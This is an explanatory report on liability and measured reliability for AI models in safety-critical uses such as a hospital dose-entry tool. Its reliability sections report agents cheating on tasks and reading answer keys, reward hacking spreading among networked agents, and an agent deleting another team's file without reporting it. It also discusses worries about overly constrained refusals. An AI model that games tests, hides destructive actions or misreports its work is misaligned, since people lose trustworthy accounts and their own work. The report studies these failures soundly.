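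Other providers' contracts don't settle the technical question either, because a provider can accept a use without warranting that the model will perform well in it. An opinion piece in Lawfare reports that xAI agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions. OpenAI announced limits like Anthropic's, but its published terms restrict autonomous weapons only where law or Department policy already requires human control.

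The Department did raise one real question about reliability, which concerned refusals. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. A refusal is a safe failure in the hospital because a pharmacist can enter the dose a few minutes later, but a military unit that depends on a model to interpret incoming data may not be able to wait that long.

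The record contains limited evidence of how often the model refuses tasks. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved Anthropic's commercial model, not the version for national security customers. That version's ban on autonomous weapons is a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce, but training can still make the model decline a task. The Department could have measured how often the model refuses by running its own tasks through it, and could do the same with whatever replaces Claude.

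## Who pays when a model with no warranty causes harm?

A warranty disclaimer binds the companies that agreed to it. A patient who receives ten times the prescribed dose has no contract with the model's provider, so the disclaimer does not normally defeat the patient's claim. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), for example, New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick after a wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but an inspection would have revealed the fault. The patient still needs a legal ground for the claim, and the available grounds vary by country and defendant.

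### One wrong dose

Suppose the hospital bought its dose-entry tool from a software company, the integrator. The hospital pays the integrator $40,000 a year, the integrator pays the provider $4,000, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. A note reads 5 mg, the tool enters 50 mg, nobody checks the entry, and the patient suffers an injury that costs $500,000.

The patient will probably sue the hospital first, because it owed the patient proper care. In many countries the patient has to show that the hospital was careless, for example by letting the tool enter doses that nobody had read. The hospital would find it hard to deny carelessness if its contract required it to review the output.

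If the hospital pays the $500,000, it can recover at most $40,000 from the integrator, which can recover at most $4,000 from the provider. The hospital then loses $460,000, the integrator $36,000 and the provider $4,000. The hospital may recover even less, because compensation paid to a patient could count as an indirect loss, which such contracts often exclude.

The patient can also try to sue the integrator or the provider directly, and no cap applies to that claim. But a provider such as OpenAI could then pass the cost to the integrator, whose indemnity to the provider is uncapped.

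| Claim | Possible ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Patient against hospital | Negligent care | Proof of carelessness |
| Patient against integrator | Negligence or a defective product | Proof of a defect and its effect |
| Patient against provider | The same, with the model as a component | The provider may blame the integrator's design |
| Hospital against integrator | Contract | Cap of $40,000 |
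| Integrator against provider | Contract | No warranty of accuracy, and a cap of $4,000 |
| Provider against integrator | Customer's indemnity | Its wording, and whether a court will enforce it |

### Software as a product in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes the patient's direct claim easier. It holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but an integrator that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

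A hospital that built the tool itself could be a manufacturer too. The definition covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a service paid for with public money can still count as a commercial activity. Merely using someone else's software does not make the user a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026) concludes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become one, although the adviser remains responsible under other rules for mistakes in the letters.

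Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, or loss of private data. A health insurer that paid for the patient's treatment may be able to take over the patient's claim. The hospital can't use the directive to recover what it spends on rechecking orders. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes but not for financial losses.

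A provider might argue that a wrong dose is only wrong information, which the directive excludes from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old law in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. This argument seems stronger for a chatbot that answers a question than for a tool that places an order, because the tool itself carries out the harmful step. Courts have not yet applied the new wording to either.

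### Defects and how to prove them

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect, or than the law requires. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a provider can't rely on a contract term that tells customers to check the output. A statement that a model is not meant for medical use may not be enough either, because courts also consider uses the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the EU directive's explanatory notes, a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm it causes.

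The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. The manufacturer may have to create new documents, such as a summary of its error logs. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds this evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Changing 5 mg to 50 mg might also qualify, since anyone can see the error by comparing the note with the order.

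In less obvious cases, the patient can ask for a presumption on the grounds that the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The patient must then show that there was probably a defect, or that the defect probably contributed to the injury, but does not have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers can also argue in their defence that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A provider could hardly claim this about wrongly copied doses, a known failure of language models, but the defence might succeed for a failure that only one rare phrase triggers. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

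If a defective model makes the tool defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either the integrator or the provider. Neither can limit this claim by contract, and national law can't cap it. But this protection covers only the injured person, and the directive expressly allows small software companies to agree with an integrator that the integrator won't seek reimbursement from them. The directive has no equivalent provision for large providers, and national law will have to settle whether their ordinary liability caps limit what an integrator can recover from them after paying a patient.

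### Which products, and in which countries

The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market "after" that date, and the old directive covered those placed on it before, so neither covered a product launched on the day itself. Reed Smith notes that a correction has since fixed this.

A model first sold in Europe in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules unless someone modifies it substantially. If an integrator launches a new tool with that model in January 2027, the integrator is liable for the whole tool under the new rules. It is less clear whether the new rules also make the provider liable for a component it sold before they applied.

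Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken initial steps, and five with no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky reports that Austria had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, although consultation on a draft had closed three weeks earlier.

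Because a directive binds states rather than private companies, a patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot normally rely on the new rules against a provider. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with those rules as far as they can. National laws implementing the directive may also differ where they should not. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain, though the directive does not clearly allow this.

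A second proposal would have helped patients who have to prove carelessness, as in the claim against the hospital. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

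### Disclaimers between businesses

American law mostly enforces the contracts between the hospital, the integrator and the provider. Under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which the states base their sales law, a seller may exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Courts start by presuming that an exclusion is unconscionable if it covers injuries from consumer goods, but not if it covers commercial losses. The section was written for goods, and access to a model over the internet may be a service, in which case courts may apply similar rules or general contract law.

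Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court held that the section also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. The section does little to help an integrator whose model misreads a dose, because the provider did not intend the error.

English law gives courts more control. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, nobody can use a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The Court of Appeal decided in *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987) that this rule protects the victim and still lets two companies agree which of them will pay the compensation. For other losses, a limit in a company's standard terms must be reasonable, and the court considers whether the company could have paid or insured itself.

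In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a software supplier's program overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low. The contract capped liability at £100,000, although the supplier had £50 million of insurance. The courts found the cap unreasonable and awarded the council much more. But a hospital can rarely use the Act if its contract with a provider is under Californian or Irish law, and English courts are often reluctant to rewrite a bargain between experienced companies of similar strength.

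### Decided cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

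The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned what a company told its own customer. It would help the patient mainly against the hospital, which could not blame the tool as if it were an independent contractor. California has since barred a similar defence. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that develops, modifies or uses an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

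*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleges that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed because the employers had allegedly handed Workday part of the job of rejecting applicants, which could make it their agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants. Neither preliminary ruling found that the software had discriminated. Both rest on employment law, so they offer the patient only an analogy for holding a supplier directly liable to people who never signed its contract.

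### Is a model a product in American law?

American courts traditionally apply strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to physical products and not to services. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether an AI chatbot counts as a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the design-defect claim. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the judge rejected a categorical argument that software falls outside product liability. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

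The judge also let claims against Google proceed. Google had allegedly contributed technology to the app's design and "substantially participated" in integrating its models, which could make it liable as a component maker (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, 2025). The ruling is weaker support for a claim against a provider that sells the same model to everyone and does not help design the hospital's tool.

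Many other suits are pending. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated a group of them, and the order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists at least nine. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. They claim strict liability, negligence and failure to warn. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October.

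The pending case most like the wrong-dose example also dates from October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, and that she died as a result. In another suit, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in treatment that ended in a pulmonary embolism. In both cases, the plaintiffs' side says that a person used the chatbot directly. A hospital patient would also have to trace the harm through an integrator.

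In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Such a defence would be harder to use against the patient, because a provider that sells to hospitals can foresee a wrong dose much more easily than a particular user's crime.

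Plaintiffs may also win without settling whether software is a product, because a negligence claim doesn't depend on that question. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that addicted young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes.

### Proving a defect that nobody can reproduce

Suppose the tool misreads one particular note in 2% of runs. An expert who reruns the note once has a 98% chance of seeing the right dose. With 100 runs, the chance of seeing at least one error is about 87%, but only if the expert can use the same model with the same settings. A patient has three years to sue under the EU directive, but a provider may withdraw a model after little more than a year. The directive's disclosure rules cover evidence the provider already has or can compile. A new experiment may not count as either, so it is unclear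 whether a court could use these rules to make a provider run a retired model again.

If the hospital has kept the note and the tool's original output, the patient can use them to show what happened and may not need evidence of a second failure. It is harder to decide whether a single wrong output makes the tool defective or whether the court should judge it by its overall error rate.

English courts have applied the old EU rules in two ways. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective because the public expected clean blood, even though no test could find the virus at first. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), on a broken hip implant, the same court was more willing to weigh a product's benefits against its risks and to ask whether the manufacturer could have avoided those risks. A tenfold overdose is probably enough to show a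 defect under the first approach, but under the second, a tool that makes one error in 1,000 entries might not be defective if the staff it replaced made three.

### When the integrator's choices cause the error

Under the EU directive, a provider is not liable for its component if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the integrator's product or to the integrator's instructions to the provider. The second defence fits a factory that makes a part to a customer's drawings. A prompt instructs the model rather than the provider's staff, so a court might treat it as part of the product's design. An integrator that retrains a model without the provider's involvement may become the manufacturer of the modified version.

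Suppose the integrator tells the tool never to leave the dose field blank. On 100 notes that contain no dose, the tool invents one in 90 cases with this instruction and in 30 without it. If the instruction never prevents an invented dose, the share of these errors that it causes is

$$\frac{90 - 30}{90} \approx 67\%.$$

The provider could argue that the instruction therefore probably caused the patient's injury. The integrator could answer that a safe model would not have invented a dose in the other 30 cases, and that the provider should have foreseen such an instruction. The court might hold both liable to the patient and leave them to divide the cost.

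Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* recommends that contracts assign each risk to the party that controls it. The supplier would answer for faults in what it delivered, and the customer for its own data, changes and failure to carry out an agreed review. This works well for an error with one cause. In the example, the provider controls the model's tendency to invent doses and the integrator controls the instruction that triples that tendency, so the contract would also need a rule for dividing the loss.

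## How reliably do current models perform when measured?

An insurer that covers the dose-entry tool and a hospital that relies on it both need to know how often the model fails. Published test scores only partly show this, because most are averages over a single run of each task. Some researchers now also measure whether a model fails on the same tasks every time, whether it can detect its own failures, and how much harm those failures cause.

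### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They split reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in repeated runs; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
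| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail; when data formats change; when users rephrase the request |
| Predictability | Match between confidence and success rate; higher confidence on successes than on failures; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of the violations |

Each robustness metric is a ratio,

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right),$$

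so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9. The Brier score is

$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the agent's stated confidence on task $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure at 95% confidence costs the agent 0.90 on that task, while a failure at 30% confidence costs only 0.09.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Safety has its own score, which is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. The team keeps it separate because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would still look good in an average.

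### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The team released a first version in February 2026 and presented the final one at the machine-learning conference ICML that summer. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to spring 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The team tested each model as an agent on two benchmarks. From GAIA, it used 165 questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer service and changes bookings in a simulated database. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. It ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed this. It also tested the agents with rephrased instructions, altered data formats and faults injected into a fifth of the tool calls. After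 each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranked third for reliability, behind one with an accuracy of 74.6%. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were much more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Reliability improved somewhat more on τ-bench, possibly because its tasks are more structured.

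The two ranges are not directly comparable, because an agent that always fails counts as consistent, and robustness is measured relative to each agent's own accuracy. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one with 62.2% scored 0.69. Weak agents therefore start with fairly high reliability scores and have less room to improve.

The separate metrics are more useful to an integrator. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.83 for consistent outcomes. Under the team's formula, a task scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four of five runs and 0.04 if it succeeds in three, so roughly 18% to 27% of tasks had mixed outcomes. On those tasks, a customer could have learned little from a single trial about what the agent would do next time.

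The most accurate agent could barely distinguish its successes from its failures, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best agent on this measure scored 0.75. If the hospital sent only low-confidence notes to a pharmacist and used a model that scored 0.54, a wrong dose would be almost as likely as a right one to go unchecked.

Agents coped well with broken tools, but several remained sensitive to rephrasing. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Two agents had almost equal accuracy (79.0% and 80.0%), but one broke a rule on about 6% of tasks and the other on about 1%.

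### Corrections and criticism

The first version of the study used an incorrect formula for outcome consistency. It gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same consistency score as one that succeeded three times. The team corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake.

The team also found that agents could obtain GAIA's answers. A file they could access contained the answer key, and in many cases an agent went directly to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. The final version prevents both.

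A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, strongly recommended the paper but questioned whether the metrics should be combined with equal weights for every use. A hospital, for example, would care far more about wrong doses than about whether the tool's running costs are steady. The reviewer also suspected that some metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count the same property twice.

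Another objection was that the agents rate their own confidence, and a different prompt might produce different ratings. Rabanser and colleagues reply that customers of commercial models usually have no other measure available. This is reasonable, since an integrator would face the same limitation. The reviewer's doubt about safety is harder to dismiss, because another language model rates the severity of each violation, and nobody has established how reliable those ratings are.

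These criticisms affect the ranking of the agents more than the evidence of mixed outcomes, which depends on neither the weights nor the judge.

### Success in every attempt

The formula for reliability over many uses also applies to repeated attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% success rate gets through eight of them without a failure only 43% of the time:

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

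The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 99.999999%. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed as pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works. Nobody chooses among the dose-entry tool's drafts, so the hospital needs something closer to pass^k.

The 43% also assumes that the agent has the same chance on every task. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, it will succeed eight times running on 90% of them. When the success rate $p_t$ varies from task to task,

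$$\text{average of } p_t^k \;\ge\; (\text{average of } p_t)^k.$$

An agent that averages 90% could succeed eight times in a row on anywhere from 43% to 90% of tasks, if repeated runs of the same task are independent. For example, if half the tasks have a success rate of 100% and the other half 80%, the share is 58%. Only repeated runs can show where an agent falls in this range.

### Fifty steps in a row

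The same arithmetic applies to a long task in which every step has to go right. With a 99% success rate per step, an agent completes 50 steps with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

To finish 99% of such tasks, it could afford only about one error in 5,000 steps.

An agent that corrects four out of five of its own mistakes does better than this. Its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and it completes about 90% of the tasks. But errors can also become more likely as a session goes on. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones became unstable. Success rates measured on short tasks would overstate how reliable such a system is on longer ones.

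Independence also fails when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If two agents each cheated 2% of the time independently, both would cheat in 0.04% of cases, but if the second cheats 44% of the time when the first does, both cheat in 0.88% of cases, which is 22 times as often.

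Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. An integrator who multiplies the error rates of agents that share a workspace could therefore badly underestimate how often they fail together.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives models software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to their success rates:

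$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $b$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but these figures still illustrate how much the horizon can shrink when the required success rate rises.

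If the model had failed at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The actual figure was less than a third of that, so task length explains only part of the difficulty. The model completed some tasks that take a person many hours and failed others that take a few minutes.

Integrators in safety-relevant fields need success rates well above 80%. Extending the same curve gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and about seven seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is too far from the data to be credible, and even the 50% horizon had a confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. But the calculation shows why a horizon of several hours does not mean that a model can safely be left unsupervised for that long.

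### Cheating on ordinary tasks

A model can also fail by making a task look finished. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models and publishes the average rate over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

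| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are convincing, but the small ones may not be real. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average of about 4% could also come from a single scenario out of 25 in which the model cheats every time, and an integrator might be able to avoid that sort of task. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.)

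The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the concern to higher-stakes settings. There is some support for this. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The dose-entry tool could also pass a check by inventing a dose, because the ordering system accepts any entry with a plausible number in the dose field. Still, a cheating rate on Gray Swan's scenarios is not an estimate of how often the tool would do this.

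Cheating also inflates other test scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

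Such audits can miss cases too. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' actions and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

### How bad are the errors?

A cheating rate or an accuracy score counts every failure equally. Medicine has some of the better attempts to measure severity. In *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Medical experts rated the benefit or harm of 4,249 possible actions. The worst model's advice carried a risk of severe harm in 22.2% of the cases, while the best models' advice was safer than that of the generalist doctors they were compared with.

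About three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test. Omissions matter for the dose-entry tool because a pharmacist reviewing its entries can see a wrong dose but not a missing drug. If the tool leaves out one of nine prescriptions, the pharmacist will see eight correct entries and miss the omission unless somebody compares the entries with the note.

The models' scores on existing AI and medical knowledge tests had a correlation of only 0.61 to 0.64 with their safety, so the scores account for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. A hospital that chose the model with the highest test score could easily miss the safest one.

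Princeton's metrics give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity violation a weight of 1, so four minor violations count as much as one severe one. Those weights may be adequate for comparing airline booking agents. But in the hospital, a fatal overdose is far worse than four entries with the wrong date format, and no weights would make it sensible to trade one against the other.

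Reports from users cover a wider range of harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from sites that programmers use. A language model classified the harm as negligible in 40.7% of the reports and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a misplaced file. The collection also doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

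### From a benchmark to the hospital

The hospital cannot use any of these figures to predict how many doses will be wrong. Benchmark designers often choose tasks hard enough to show differences between the best models, and copying a dose may be much easier. An agent that fails 20% of Princeton's tasks might get only 0.01% of doses wrong, or it might do badly on one clinic's abbreviations, which no public benchmark contains.

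A score also reflects the combination of model, instructions, tools and settings that was tested. Rabanser and colleagues used a single agent program for each benchmark, and acknowledge that a different program could have produced a very different reliability profile. The hospital may be using a different version of the model from the one in the published results, and versions can differ. For example, in Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

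Errors in the answer key also affect measured reliability. When the Princeton team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents and their confidence matched their results more closely. Some correct answers had been marked wrong. The hospital has the same reason to have two pharmacists agree on the correct doses in its test notes.

Public results can still help the hospital exclude models that cheat often or vary widely between runs, and choose a few to test on its own notes. That test must be much larger than τ-bench's 26 tasks, since even a test on 1,000 notes cannot reliably distinguish a tool that gets one dose in 1,000 wrong from one that gets three wrong.

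## How much testing does a failure-rate claim need?

Suppose the hospital runs its tool on 3,000 randomly chosen old notes and pharmacists find no wrong doses. The hospital can then rule out failure rates so high that a clean result would have been very unlikely. It cannot conclude that the tool never fails, because a tool that gets one dose in 3,000 wrong has a 37% chance of passing the same test.

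### The rule of three

If the tool fails on each note independently with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ notes without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the hospital rules out every $p$ for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate it cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. About 3,000 clean notes support a claim of at most one error in 1,000. A claim of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean notes, which is as many as the hospital writes in 18 months.

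The 95% confidence level means that a tool with an error rate above one in 1,000 would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this tool's error rate is below one in 1,000. That probability also depends on how good the tool was likely to be before testing.

A good tool can also fail the test. If its true error rate is one in 10,000, it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 notes. The hospital can reduce this risk with a longer test that allows for a few errors. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 with one error and 6.30 with two, so the hospital could still claim one in 1,000 after one error in about 4,700 notes or two in about 6,300. The same tool would pass the 6,300-note test 97% of the time. Hardware engineers use an equivalent formula. In ReliaWiki's *Exponential Chi-Squared Example*, showing with 90% confidence that a component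 has an 85% chance of surviving 500 hours takes 16,374 hours of testing with no more than two failures.

The hospital has to choose its pass rule before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to test 3,000 notes but, after finding one error, extends the test to 4,700 and passes the tool if it finds no more. With this option to extend, a tool with an error rate of one in 1,000 has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

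If the hospital rewrites the tool's instructions after an error, the count goes back to zero, because the new instructions could cause errors on notes that the old ones handled correctly. Daniels and Tudor (2022) make a similar point about conventional software in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Running a program for 10,000 hours while repairing ten faults is much weaker evidence of reliability than running it for 10,000 hours without a failure.

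### Tests that match the hospital's notes

The bound applies only to the mix of inputs that the test notes represent. A component's operational profile is the mix of inputs it receives in actual use, including how often each kind occurs. A random sample of the hospital's recent notes follows this profile as long as next year's notes resemble last year's.

Testers who want to find faults choose unusual inputs, such as faint scans, rare drugs and odd abbreviations. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes this kind of testing from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. A classic IBM study, which Zhao cites, found that about a third of the faults in nine large software products each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing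 one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

The hospital can use difficult notes in an acceptance test if it corrects for their frequency. Suppose difficult notes are 5% of the total but half of a 3,000-note test, and the tool makes 15 errors on them and none on the ordinary notes. The raw error rate is one in 200. The corrected estimate is

$$0.05 \times \frac{15}{1{,}500} + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.0005,$$

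or one in 2,000. But the 1,500 clean ordinary notes only rule out rates above one in 500 for notes of that kind, so the hospital can't yet claim one in 2,000 overall.

### Safety integrity levels

The safety standard IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels according to how rarely they must fail dangerously. The levels also determine how rigorously engineers have to develop the system. The standard limits dangerous failures per demand for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for functions that work more often or continuously.

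Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands, along with the failure-free experience that an annex to the standard associates with each level at 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 300 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
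| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million (34,000 years) |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 300,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

These test lengths are for the strict end of each band. The lenient end takes a tenth as long, but even the weakest hourly claim, $10^{-5}$, needs 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

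The dose-entry tool is not a safety function, but converting its error rate to the same scale is still useful. The tool reads about 23 notes an hour. If every wrong dose counts as dangerous, one error in 100,000 notes is $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ dangerous failures an hour, 23 times the limit for level 1. To show that the tool meets that limit, the hospital would need to test it on about 6.8 million notes without an error, and it would take 34 years to write that many.

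### Why testing cannot support the lowest rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. A system that just met this limit would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years to see one fail.

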